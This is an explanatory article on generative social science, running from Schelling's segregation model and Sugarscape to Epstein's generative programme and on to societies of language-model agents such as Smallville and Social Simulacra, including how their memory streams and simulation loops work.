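# Generative social science: artificial societies built from language models

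## What is generative social science, and what did it mean before language models?

Generative social science explains a social pattern, such as a segregated city or a skewed distribution of wealth, by growing it in a simulated population. The researcher builds an artificial society of many individuals, lets them interact, and checks whether the pattern appears. Until about 2022, researchers almost always wrote the rules for how these individuals behaved. Many now use large language models instead. These programs have learned from huge amounts of text how people write and talk, and they produce each individual's speech and decisions from a written description of the person and the situation. Liu, Shang and colleagues write in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) that the aim is still explanation, but the rules work differently, because a language model interprets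 a sentence where a program used to execute an instruction.

The basic tool is the agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many agents act and interact while the modeller observes the result. An agent can stand for a person, a household or a firm. Agents are placed in an environment, such as a grid, a map or a network of contacts, and usually respond only to what is near them. The tool is about as old as the computer. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) dates the first social-science doctorate built on computer simulation to about five years after the ENIAC, the first programmable computer, began operating. The most famous example, though, doesn't need a computer.

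### Schelling's segregation model

In the late 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much segregation could come from individual choices alone, without laws, landlords or income differences pushing people apart. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he arranged 70 people, 35 of each of two kinds, in random order along a line. Each person's neighbours are the four nearest people on either side, or fewer near the ends, and each person wants at least half of them to be of the same kind as themselves. Anyone who is dissatisfied moves to the nearest point on the line where they would be satisfied, squeezing in between two others. Dissatisfied people move in turn from left to right, without anticipating what others will do.

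At the start, 26 people are discontented. (The earlier *Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1969) counts 24 for what seems to be the same line.) Each move changes the neighbourhoods that the mover leaves and enters, so some contented people become discontented and some discontented people no longer need to move. After one round, eight people are newly discontented. After a second round, everyone is content, and the line consists of six solid blocks averaging about twelve people each.

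In the final arrangement, 81.5% of neighbour relations join people of the same kind, although each person only wanted at least half of their neighbours to be like them. Counting every neighbour of every person gives 540 relations (70 times 8, less 20 for the missing neighbours at the two ends). The six blocks have five boundaries between them, and ten pairs of people live within four places of each other across each boundary. That makes 50 mixed pairs, or 100 mixed relations, and leaves 440 between people of the same kind. Thirty of the 70 people have no neighbour of the other kind.

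The rule did not require this, since a line that alternated the two kinds would give everyone exactly four like neighbours out of eight, and nobody would move. No person in the model wants a neighbourhood that is four-fifths his own kind, so the blocks are a case of emergence, the appearance of a group-level pattern that nobody wrote into any individual agent.

Schelling got much the same result in two dimensions, on a board of 13 rows by 16 columns holding 138 pieces. A piece's neighbours are those on the eight surrounding squares, and a discontented piece moves to the nearest vacant square that suits it. The share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four-fifths. He also found effects that are hard to guess from the rule. When one group is a small minority, it forms larger blocks, because chance seldom puts enough of its members close together to start a block, and they all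 converge on the few places where it did. When he limited how far people could travel, and let those with nothing suitable in range settle for three like neighbours out of eight, everyone still got the neighbourhood they wanted, with less travelling than under free movement.

Schelling was cautious about applying this to American cities. He set aside organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and accepted that individual choice might matter less than either. His model shows that mild preferences can be enough to separate people, but it does not show that they caused the separation in Chicago.

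### Sugarscape

The agents in Schelling's model had one preference and one kind of move. In *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, gave their agents eyesight, a metabolism and a landscape to live off. They called their program Sugarscape.

*Sugarscape* (Isaac, 2024), a teaching account of the model, gives the standard set-up. The landscape is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around. Each cell can hold 0 to 4 units of sugar, and the sugar is arranged in two rich peaks with a valley between them and desert around them. The model has 250 agents. Each starts with 5 to 25 units of sugar, burns 1 to 4 units per step, sees 1 to 6 cells along the rows and columns, and has a maximum age of 60 to 100 steps. At every step, each cell regrows one unit, up to its capacity. Then the agents move in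 random order. Each goes to the free cell in its view with the most sugar, choosing the nearest if several tie, collects all the sugar there and burns the amount it needs for that step. An agent that runs out of sugar dies, and a new one with random traits replaces it.

Since no cell ever holds more than 4 units of sugar, an agent that burns 4 a step can never save any, while one that burns 1 can save up to 3 a step. An agent born deep in the desert with 5 units of sugar, a metabolism of 4 and a vision of one cell dies after two steps. Tyson (1997), in *Artificial Societies*, a magazine report on the project, reports that highly skewed wealth appeared in run after run under many variations of the rules. Some of that inequality comes from the agents' unequal endowments, and the rest comes from where they happen to start and which agents already occupy the good cells.

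Epstein and Axtell then added more rules to the model. When they introduced seasons, agents migrated or hibernated. When they added reproduction and cultural traits, two distinct tribes formed around the two peaks, and population growth drove them into the lowlands between, where they fought and competed for cultural dominance. When they added a second resource, spice, and let agents trade, a market appeared.

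The more instructive experiments switch one rule on or off and leave the rest alone. One population with poor eyesight and a high metabolism died out every time. When the modellers let the same population trade, it survived, with long swings in its numbers, because agents who had only sugar could deal with agents who had only spice. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, reports that when parents could leave their sugar to their children, the population's average eyesight stayed lower than it did without inheritance. Rich children survived with poor vision, so selection worked less strongly against it. He also describes a test of standard economics in which traders with fixed tastes settled towards an equilibrium price, but the market stayed far from equilibrium when tastes could spread from agent to agent like other cultural traits.

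Even a model with rules this simple can be hard to rebuild. Isaac points out that the book describes the terrain in words and a picture, without an algorithm, and that later programmers have had to work out the map from the image.

### The motto and its logic

In his 1999 article, Epstein turned this practice into a programme. He argued that explaining a large-scale regularity requires showing how individuals who differ from one another, with nobody directing them, could produce it through local interaction. These individuals typically have "bounded rationality", meaning limited information and limited ability to process it. The researcher tests an explanation by placing such agents in a suitable environment, giving them simple rules, and seeing whether their interactions produce the regularity.

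He summed this up in a motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, shortened it to "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it" and gave its logical form:

∀x (¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

Here x ranges over social regularities, Gx means that some set of agents and rules generates x, Ex means that x has an explanation, and ⊃ means "implies". So for every x, if nobody has generated x, nobody has explained it.

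The criticism was aimed at economists and game theorists, who often treat a pattern as explained once they have shown that it is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no individual gains by changing only their own behaviour. Complete segregation in Schelling's model is such an equilibrium, since nobody wants to be the first to move into the other group's area. This explains why a segregated town stays segregated, but not how a mixed town becomes segregated, which the line of 70 shows.

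Even if an equilibrium exists, a society may not reach it in any reasonable time. Epstein cites a model he built with Axtell and the economist Peyton Young, in which agents bargain over shares and carry an arbitrary tag, such as a colour. Fair division is provably the most probable state in the long run. But if the society starts out unequal, the time needed to reach fair division grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memory, and it is already immense with 100 agents who remember ten encounters.

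The longer wording of the motto is easier to defend. In 1999 Epstein restricted his claim to how regularities form, and granted that an equilibrium proof arguably does explain why a regularity persists. The short version, which is the one people remember, drops that restriction.

The positive half of the programme rests on generative sufficiency. A set of agents and rules, which Epstein calls a "microspecification", is generatively sufficient for a pattern if running it produces the pattern, whether or not the real pattern arises that way. Schelling's rule is generatively sufficient for segregation. Running the program is enough to demonstrate sufficiency, and Epstein held that each run is also a strict deduction from the rules.

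### Why growing a pattern is not yet explaining it

According to the motto, growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it, but Epstein denies that it is sufficient. One of his examples involves the Anasazi, a people of the American Southwest whose settlements he and his colleagues had simulated. If the artificial Anasazi had reached the right settlement pattern by stumbling around backwards and blindfolded, nobody would accept that as an explanation. In the 1999 article he used Barnsley's fern, a mathematical recipe that draws a very convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a bit of root, which is not how ferns grow.

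Several plausible sets of rules can grow the same pattern, which is a harder problem than ruling out absurd rules. Segregation is the best-studied case. Schelling noted that in a second model, where people enter or leave a single shared neighbourhood, the results are identical whether people dislike the other group or actually like a mixture up to some limit. *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* shows that segregation can arise even if every agent strictly prefers perfect integration. In *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2008), agents who actively seek diversity segregate if they respond to small changes in a neighbourhood's make-up, and integrate if they respond only when the mixture crosses a threshold.

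Real preferences also seem to produce segregation in Schelling's model. *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (2025) reports a 1991 study by Clark that put preferences from American surveys into the model. Segregation emerged even though these preferences did not match Schelling's assumptions.

As Schelling noted in 1971, one usually cannot infer individual motives from an aggregate pattern. A segregated city is therefore weak evidence of what its residents want, and a model that reproduces the segregation adds little to that evidence. Motives matter for policy, because a campaign for tolerance might help if people segregate out of intolerance but might do nothing if they would segregate even while preferring perfect integration.

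Epstein's remedy was to study individuals more closely. When two models grow the pattern equally well, researchers should prefer the one whose rules better describe how people behave, and laboratory experiments can help to decide which that is. The problem did not worry him much in 1999, because most of social science had no generative accounts at all and having too many would have been "an embarrassment of riches". By 2005 he was suggesting that a computer could search for the rules that come closest to producing a target pattern, an idea that he and others later pursued as inverse generative social science.

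### Validation and calibration

Calibration means choosing values for a simulation's adjustable settings, usually so that it agrees with known facts. Validation means checking a simulation against evidence about the thing it is meant to represent. In a Schelling model of a real town, a modeller could calibrate by using a survey to set the share of like neighbours that households demand, and validate by comparing the blocks that form with a census map. If the modeller instead adjusts that share until the blocks match the map, the match is no longer evidence for the model, because the share was chosen to produce it.

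A segregation model can be validated at two levels, by comparing the pattern it produces with a census map and by checking whether households really move when the model has them move. According to *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs*, Gilbert concluded in 2002 that these models need validation at both levels because so many rules produce segregation.

The Anasazi project was a serious attempt at generative social science before language models. Epstein and his colleagues, including archaeologists, simulated Long House Valley in north-eastern Arizona between the years 800 and 1300. They had yearly reconstructions of water, drought and potential maize harvest for each hectare, and they knew the number and location of households from the archaeological record. They put artificial households where the real ones stood in 800, gave them rules for choosing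 homes and farm plots, and compared the simulation with the recorded history. It reproduced the turning points in population, including a crash around 1300, and some of the movement of settlements. However, it generally produced too many people, and some households remained in the valley after the real Anasazi had all left.

Epstein inferred that the land could still have fed some of them, so institutional or cultural factors must have helped drive them out. This is a reasonable guess, but the model overestimates the population throughout, so it may also overestimate what the valley could support in its last years. Epstein valued the fact that the model could fail, and in one respect did.

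In work with language models, "calibration" has taken on a looser meaning. Liu and colleagues calibrate a simulated world by checking that it runs as specified, that agents can take the actions under study, and that the outcome has room to rise or fall. In their segregation study, some households must be willing and able to move, since otherwise segregation could not change. A world can pass these checks without resembling any real town, and the researchers say their method does not replace checks against human data.

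### Language models, prompts and personas

Researchers brought in language models to address weaknesses in earlier agent-based models. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) identifies two that had limited the use of these models in social science. The models were weakly grounded in data, and their agents were too simple, with little room for emotion, memory, storytelling or social norms. A Sugarscape agent, for example, consists of a few numbers and a rule for moving. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the older agents exchanged abstract signals and had no background knowledge of the world.

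A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model predicts each token in an enormous body of human writing, and training adjusts these values to improve its predictions. Once trained, it can compute a probability for every possible next token after any text. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers generally train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but it still writes this way.

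The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and the text that the model adds is the completion. The probabilities depend on all the text so far, so a different prompt gives different probabilities even though the network itself has not changed. One model can therefore write as many different people. A persona is a description of a person, placed in the prompt so that the model continues as that person would. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Popowski and colleagues, 2022) includes a persona called "Yuna Kim", a tennis fan who supports Roger Federer, for whom the model wrote a post regretting his defeat the night before. For "Jack Kane", a struggling musician and a troll, it wrote a post asking whether the Grammys were rigged. The behaviour comes from regularities in the training text, which included a great deal of social media, and not from rules written about tennis fans or trolls.

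The output differs from run to run because the program usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In a hypothetical example, a model playing a household gives a probability of 0.7 to staying and 0.3 to moving, and ten such households decide independently. On average three move, but none move in about one run in 35, and at least five move in about one run in seven. Each move changes the neighbours' next prompts, so two runs from the same starting point can end very differently. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens, and at its lowest the program takes the most likely token every time.

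Older simulations also used random numbers, but Epstein pointed out that a computer generates them from a starting value, the seed, so anyone who saves the seed can repeat a run exactly. Researchers can often do something similar with a language model on their own machines, but they have much less control over one rented from a company, which may withdraw or replace it. Holme and Tsvetkova cite the models' randomness and the speed at which they change as reasons why such studies are hard to replicate.

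Park and colleagues saw some use in the variation because their tool could show a designer several possible replies to the same post, such as a troll's insult, sympathy from another struggling author, or a sales pitch from someone offering paid coaching. But nobody can read the rule behind such lifelike behaviour, and *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) warns that these agents may obscure the mechanisms that a theory is about.

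Researchers began using language models in this tradition in 2022. One of the first examples was *Social Simulacra*, which Park and colleagues released that August and presented at the UIST conference that autumn. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 to fill trial versions of online communities with invented members, so that designers could see what might go wrong before real people joined. ChatGPT came out that November, and in 2023 Park and other colleagues published a simulated village of 25 agents, which Holme and Tsvetkova credit with making the method popular.

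## How does generating a society differ from measuring one?

In 2022, Park and colleagues filled online communities with invented members, while most social scientists who worked with computers were studying real people. Their field, computational social science, uses computation and large data sets to study society, mostly by measuring what people have done. Generative social science asks what sort of individuals, interacting in what way, could have produced those measurements. Language models have brought the two approaches closer together because the same model can sort real posts or write invented ones by the million.

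### The measuring tradition

Computational social science took its present shape around a short article in *Science*, *Life in the network* (Lazer, Pentland and colleagues, 2009). The article started from the observation that people now leave "digital breadcrumbs" when they send emails, pay by card, carry phones that record their location and post their opinions online. Until then, most research on human relationships had relied on asking people once about their contacts, and theories of social networks rested mostly on snapshots of a few dozen people. The new records followed millions of people over months or years.

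Researchers call such records digital traces. Holme and Tsvetkova point out that, unlike surveys and censuses, these records are not collected mainly for science. A phone company's call log covers only its own customers, and it doesn't show why anyone called. Still, traces can reveal things that a questionnaire would miss. Lazer and colleagues give the example of a German bank where researchers tracked emails and face-to-face conversations for a month. Productivity correlated with the total amount of communication, but not with either kind alone.

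Text became another source of data. In the 2000s and 2010s, sociologists took up techniques such as topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they contain, to make culture measurable (Castelle 2026, *Is Language Social Action?*). Websites also made large experiments cheap. Researchers could recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and by the mid-2010s more than a thousand papers a year relied on it. Watts (2014) compared the new instruments to a telescope and a particle collider for social science, and presented them as a complement to simulation.

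The 2009 article also noted that computational social science was already happening on a large scale inside Google, Yahoo and the National Security Agency. It warned that the field might stay there, or that a few privileged academics might publish papers from private data that nobody else could check.

People disagree about whether agent-based modelling belongs to computational social science. Watts and Lazer (2025), in *Computational social science*, trace the field's origins to agent-based modelling in the late 1990s, and Castelle counts it as one of four strands, alongside network analysis, text analysis and machine learning. *FuturICT* (2012) likewise describes a field that ran computer experiments on artificial societies before it turned to big data. In practice, though, people have come to associate the name with measurement.

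### Why measurement overtook simulation

In 2001 the US National Academy of Sciences held a colloquium on agent-based modelling, and its proceedings presented the method as the leading force in the renewal of social science. Modellers founded a journal in 1998 and a European association in 2003, and held a world conference in Kyoto in 2006. By the end of the decade they were losing their leading role. Conte and Paolucci (2014) note in *On agent-based modeling and computational social science* that the North American modellers' association had folded and that its successor called itself the Computational Social Science Society.

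Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, date the stall in agent-based modelling to 2010 and attribute it largely to the arrival of digital trace data. While data were scarce, modellers could reasonably assume plausible rules. Once digital traces were plentiful, journals began asking modellers to calibrate and validate their models against them, and many could not. Small changes in starting conditions often alter a model's results, and there are many settings to adjust. Ten settings with five plausible values each give nearly ten million (5¹⁰) possible versions, before any repeat runs to average out chance. Researchers who tried to replicate published models almost never succeeded, and some findings turned out to come from software bugs.

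Conte and Paolucci, who worked in a simulation laboratory in Rome, also blamed their fellow modellers. On principle, modellers kept agents as simple as possible and looked for the smallest set of rules that would produce a pattern. Of the 38 simulation papers that the field's main journal published in 2013, 30 followed this principle. But if the rules are arbitrary, a critic can ask why anyone should keep them when a statistical model predicts the same outcome more accurately. Holme and Tsvetkova recall that machine learning could at the time predict some kinds of behaviour better than experts' theories could, and that the boldest commentators announced an "end of theory".

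Conte and Paolucci replied that an accurate forecast can leave the cause unknown. Their example is a popular politician who suddenly loses support. People may lose confidence in their opinion as they see others abandon it. Or they may cling to it because they have committed themselves, hide it once it becomes unpopular, and finally give it up because the pretence is uncomfortable. Either process has a tipping point, and a good statistical model might predict the date of the collapse without identifying which process caused it. Anyone who wanted to make opinions more stable would need to know, since raising people's confidence would help in the first case but not in the second.

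The argument is sound, but agent-based modelling did not regain its lead in computational social science. *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* describes agent-based modellers as "largely neglected" in a field that had turned to data. The method survived elsewhere, and *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* lists public health, criminology and migration research among the fields that now accept it.

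### Three uses of a language model

Social researchers use language models both to measure societies and to generate them. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) arranges these uses on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, a model without memory classifies or summarises the text it receives. At the next, it plays a consistent role, and at the highest, a large population of agents interact and adapt to one another. For social scientists, the main uses are labelling real data, standing in for survey respondents one at a time, and populating an artificial society. All three consist of sending prompts and collecting text, but they support different conclusions.

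Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a social media platform drives left-wing and right-wing users apart by showing the most popular posts first. Lazer and colleagues' article includes an early measurement of this kind of division, a map of American political blogs in 2004. The map colours each blog by political side and shows the links within and between the two sides.

A language model lets the researcher measure more than links. It can label every reply that crosses the political divide as hostile or not, which gives a yearly rate of hostility, but it may mislabel some replies. Suppose hostile replies rise from 10% to 20% of the total, and the model catches 70% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate then rises from 11.5% to 18%, so a doubling looks like an increase of just over half. Errors are worse when they differ between camps. If both camps are hostile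 in 20% of their replies, but the model catches 80% of one camp's hostility and only 50% of the other's because it misses their slang, the measured rates are 20% and 14%, again assuming it flags 5% of harmless replies.

Researchers can correct such errors by labelling a sample by hand, estimating how often the model is wrong for each camp, and working backwards. Here, (18 − 5) / (70 − 5) gives the true 20%. This depends on people agreeing about what counts as hostile. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, report a test in which ChatGPT beat both crowd workers and trained annotators at tasks such as identifying a text's topic or stance. In another test, it agreed with crowd workers about 80% of the time on hateful, offensive or toxic content, and was more consistent on harmless posts than on harmful ones. Newer models probably do better, but no model can match all the human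 labellers when they disagree with each other.

In the second use, the researcher gives the model personas for several thousand users and asks each persona survey questions. Polarisation is particularly hard to measure this way because it depends on how widely opinions vary as well as on the averages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, note that models tend to give less varied output after the training that makes them helpful and inoffensive. If two camps average 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, each with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1.5, about a quarter of each camp is on the other camp's side of the midpoint. If the model gets both averages right but halves the spread, that share falls to about one in eleven, and the public looks far more divided than it is.

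Simulated respondents also never interact. The researcher can ask them how they feel about the other side, or how they think the platform has affected them, but one user's post cannot change another user's mind.

The third use adds that interaction. The researcher builds a copy of the platform and fills it with language-model agents that read and answer one another's posts. The researcher then runs it many times with the most popular posts first and many times with the newest first. Since everything else is the same, a consistent difference in polarisation must come from the ranking. Outsiders can rarely run such an experiment on the real platform.

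The difference among simulated users may not hold for real ones, though. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents showed the herd effect, where later voters follow an early like or dislike, more strongly than people do. In the imagined experiment, agents like these would make popularity ranking seem more powerful than it is, and the error would grow because each exaggerated reaction becomes part of what the next agent reads. A hand-labelled sample can't correct this error, because the researcher can check a label against a real post but has no record of how real users would have behaved under a ranking that the platform never tried.

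### What each approach needs from the other

Generating a society takes a lot of measurement. In the platform experiment, surveys can supply the personas, and digital traces can supply the network of followers and how often people post. Researchers can test the result against traces recorded later.

Simulation also helps measurement. The blog map can't show how the two camps formed. Bloggers may have linked to people who already agreed with them, or they may have come to agree with the people they linked to. Simulating both processes would show how their histories differ, such as whether links or opinions change first, and researchers could then look for those differences in the data. Conte and Paolucci proposed a cycle in which large data sets reveal the critical moments, agent-based models test hypotheses about the behaviour behind them, experiments check those hypotheses against real people,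 and the results improve the next round of data analysis.

Language models complicate the cycle because they already contain measurements, in a sense. Their training text is an enormous collection of digital traces, including arguments, advice, news, fiction and complaints. No rule-defined simulation has started with so much information about how people talk. But nobody drew this text as a sample. It over-represents people who write a lot in public, and it's often unclear who they were. Developers also decide what text to include and how to adjust the model afterwards, usually without publishing the details. In 2009, Lazer and colleagues worried that public findings would rest on private data such as phone records, and the same concern now applies to simulated people.

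Language models are also trained on social science. A model trained on studies of the 2004 blogs may divide its simulated bloggers into two camps because it is reproducing a result from its training data. This is called data leakage, and it makes a match with a well-known finding weaker evidence than a match with one that could not have been in the training data.

### Can a simulation's output count as data?

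Before language models, the difference between generating a society and measuring one was fairly clear. James Coleman, an early computational sociologist, suggested in 1961 that "simulation" might be the wrong word for his work, because he wasn't trying to mirror a real society in detail. He was putting theoretical processes into a computer to see what behaviour they generated. Epstein similarly saw each run as a deduction from the rules. Schelling's 70 people were invented, so nobody would treat them as housing survey data.

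Language-model agents are harder to classify because their behaviour does derive from observations of people, though very indirectly. Their answers resemble a forecast calculated from old surveys. A forecast can be accurate and useful, but it contains no new observations, so making more forecasts doesn't add more people. Suppose that 50% of real users would unfollow a friend over politics, but each simulated user has a 60% chance of doing so. With 100 simulated users, the usual margin of error is about ten points either way, just about wide enough to include the true figure. With 10,000 it is about one point, so the researcher would be very confident in an estimate that is about ten points too high.

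Argyle and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers state their target of inference, meaning what the results are supposed to tell us about. When a study tests how simulated people respond to a treatment, they argue, the immediate target is the language model. The output is good data about what that model does with those prompts, but it becomes evidence about people only once researchers have shown that the model behaves as people do in comparable cases. When a language model delivers a treatment, such as a persuasive message, to human volunteers, their reactions are ordinary data about people, and the researchers need only check that the model delivered the intended message.

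### The debate over social physics

In August 2026 the journal *Sociologica* published a debate on whether AI brings social science closer to physics or to the interpretation of meaning. Marres (2026) introduces the debate in *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* with the history of the phrase "social physics". Auguste Comte used it in the nineteenth century for a science that would find the laws of society as astronomers had found the laws of the planets. Digital traces revived this hope, and Marres quotes Watts as saying that "we have finally found our telescope".

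Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, think the hope for a social physics rests on confusing two kinds of complexity. Systems complexity emerges from simple parts, as in a flock of birds or Schelling's model of segregation. Anthropological complexity comes from meaning, which is ambiguous and keeps changing. A nation or a market exists because people believe in it, and people can learn what researchers say about them and act differently as a result. Törnberg and Uitermark call this capacity reflexivity and think it rules out fixed laws of society.

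That is a strong argument against universal laws, which some researchers do look for. Keuschnigg, Lovsjö and Hedström (2017), in *Analytical sociology and computational social science*, observe that computer scientists and physicists in the field often see their main task as finding regularities they regard as "social laws". The argument is weaker against Schelling or Epstein, who wanted mechanisms that could produce a pattern. A mechanism can be real even if people who understand it can sometimes stop it, as when neighbours agree not to move out. Törnberg and Uitermark accept Schelling's model as a thought experiment. They object that it takes for granted the two groups and their preferences, which a study of real segregation would have to explain, and that it hides the role of property and state power.

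They expect language-model agents to help with reflexivity, because such agents can discuss a norm, reject it or persuade others to reinterpret it. But they think modellers lose the readable rules of the older models. They also doubt that the new simulations address power, institutions or inherited inequality. A modeller could write a landlord or a court into the simulated world, much as Epstein and Axtell wrote in inheritance, but the institution would then be another assumption, and the simulation would not explain its origins.

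Castelle complains that both traditions neglected language. Agents in older models could cooperate, defect, trade or move house, but he had never seen one speak. Text analysts studied language, but as a source of measurements, and paid little attention to what people do by speaking, such as promising, insulting or giving orders. He contrasts the simulated village that Park and other colleagues published in 2023 with *The Sims*, the computer game that inspired it. Characters in the game have needs such as hunger, stored as numbers that fall over time, and choose among nearby objects to satisfy them. The villagers' goals and actions are all text, which the model composes from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

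Castelle suggests that simulations like this may be an existence proof that language is social action. They show that much recognisable social life can be generated from language alone. But the modellers gave the villagers little besides language, so the simulations' success can't settle how much social life among people depends on it. Castelle himself lists the lack of a body among the mismatches between these agents and humans. In Marres's summary, another contributor, Carrie Friese, goes further, arguing that interpretation depends on bodies, feelings and particular places, most of which computational methods strip away. A villager can talk about being hungry, but the simulation doesn't track its energy, so it can't starve, as an agent in Sugarscape can.

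## How is a society of language-model agents built and run?

An agent in Sugarscape looks at nearby cells, moves to the best one and eats, and then the next agent takes its turn. A society of language-model agents runs on much the same loop, except that the program describes the surroundings in words and a language model writes what the agent does next. The best-known example is Smallville, the village that Castelle compared with *The Sims*. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) gave it 25 inhabitants, with houses, a café, a pub, a college and a park.

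### One step of the loop

Late one afternoon in Smallville, John Lin, a pharmacist, is at home, and his son Eddy, a music student, is taking a short walk in the garden. In one step of the simulation, the two start a conversation.

1. The environment reports what John can see. A server keeps a record of where every agent is, what it is doing and what state every object is in, and it sends John whatever lies within a preset distance. Here, that includes Eddy's walk.
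2. The program stores this observation in John's memory and searches the memory for anything related. It finds that Eddy is John's son, that he is composing a piece for a class, and that he likes to walk in the garden when he thinks about music.
3. The program assembles a prompt from a summary of John's character, the date and time, what John is doing, the observation and the retrieved memories. The prompt ends by asking whether John should react and, if so, how.
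4. The model suggests that John ask Eddy about the composition. The program rewrites the rest of John's plan for the day and asks the model for his opening words. Those words reach Eddy as an observation, and the program searches Eddy's memory before the model writes his reply.
5. The environment updates, and the server moves the figures on the map. When an action involves an object, the program asks the model what happens to the object, so a coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee" when someone makes an espresso.
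6. The program does the same for the other agents, moves the clock forward and starts again.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation*, write such a step as one equation:

xᵢ(t+1) = U( xᵢ(t), { xⱼ(t) : j ∈ N(i) } )

Here xᵢ(t) is the state of agent i at step t, including its opinion, profile and memory. N(i) is the set of agents whose messages reach i, and U is the operation that produces i's next state. In older models of opinion, U might average the neighbours' opinions. With language-model agents, U consists of a prompt and the model's reply, so the modeller writes only part of U but still writes nearly all the rest of the simulation.

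### What the modeller still decides

The modeller starts with the personas. Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph about each villager, and the program split it into the villager's first memories. John's paragraph describes a shopkeeper who loves to help people. It also lists the neighbours he knows well, those he has only heard of, and his good opinion of one of them, Sam Moore. So the paragraphs also set the village's starting social network and some of the villagers' opinions.

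Next, the modeller decides who sees what. In Smallville this depends on distance, and each villager also has a personal map of the places they have seen, which can go out of date while they are elsewhere. On a simulated social media platform, it depends on who follows whom and how the feed ranks posts. Xu and colleagues' system ranks each agent's neighbours by how easily their messages reach that agent through the network. It puts the top neighbours' messages first in the prompt and shortens or drops the rest. This shortens the prompt, but it assumes that people listen most to the neighbours whose messages reach them most easily.

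The allowed actions range from a yes or no to anything an agent can describe. Smallville allows the latter, so the program has to work out where each action takes place. It lists the areas a villager knows and has the model pick one, then a room in that area, then an object in the room. Villagers still made mistakes that fixed rules would have prevented. Some walked into an occupied bathroom in the college dormitory, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people, and others entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues suggest relabelling the room a "one-person bathroom". In Sugarscape, the code allows only one agent per cell.

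Finally, the modeller decides the order of moves and how much time passes between them. Schelling's dissatisfied people took turns moving, starting from the left, and each saw the result of the previous move. Agents who all move at once respond to a situation that is already out of date. Any of these choices can change the result.

### A forerunner without memory

*Social Simulacra*, the 2022 tool for trying out online communities, ran on a much simpler loop. The designer describes the community's purpose and rules and supplies about ten personas, which GPT-3 expands into a thousand. GPT-3 also writes the posts, but the modeller's rules set who speaks and how long a conversation lasts. The program picks a persona and has GPT-3 write a post. It then chooses at random whether anyone replies, and does so again after each reply, up to about eight replies. The chance of a reply varies from thread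 to thread around an average of 0.65. At exactly 0.65, a thread gets about 1.8 replies on average. Each reply is equally likely to come from someone new or from someone already in the thread.

To test the tool, Park and colleagues recreated 50 communities on Reddit, a large discussion site, that had opened after GPT-3 was trained, so the model could not repeat their posts. Participants saw a real conversation next to a generated one and had to pick the real one. They were wrong 41% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 32% when paid workers wrote the fake conversations. Participants' error rate fell to 34% when the tool worked without the personas and to 21% when it worked without the description of the community, so the community's purpose and rules did more to make the conversations convincing than the members' characters did.

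Sixteen people who had designed or moderated online communities also tried the tool, and all saw something they had not expected. One had planned a page listing events in Pittsburgh and found simulated members looking for friends to go with. These surprises fit the researchers' aim, which was to show what might happen in a community rather than forecast what would.

### The memory stream

A thread of eight replies fits in a prompt, but in 2023 two days of village life did not. Even a long history that fits can distract the model. Park and colleagues first tried giving the model a summary of everything that had happened to Isabella Rodriguez, an agent who works at the café, and asking what she was passionate about. The model answered vaguely about collaboration and cleanliness.

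They replaced the summary with a memory stream, a list of everything a villager has experienced, written in plain English. Each entry records when the program created it and when the program last retrieved it. When an agent needs to act, the program scores every entry against the current situation and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt, as many as will fit. The score is a sum of three parts:

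score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry, so an entry that the program retrieves often keeps a high score. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10, which the model gives when the program creates the entry. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking out a crush got an 8. For relevance, the program turns the entry and the current situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar meanings. The relevance score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way.

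These parts are on different scales, so the program rescales each one, setting the lowest value in the memory to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose Isabella has only three memories when her friend Maria walks into the café. In this invented example, each cell shows the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
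| Isabella is setting out the pastries | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Isabella and Maria talked about planning a party | 24 | 0.887 → 0.00 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.00 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 3 | 0.985 → 0.91 | 3 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.11 |

The party wins, although it is the oldest memory, and Isabella will probably bring it up.

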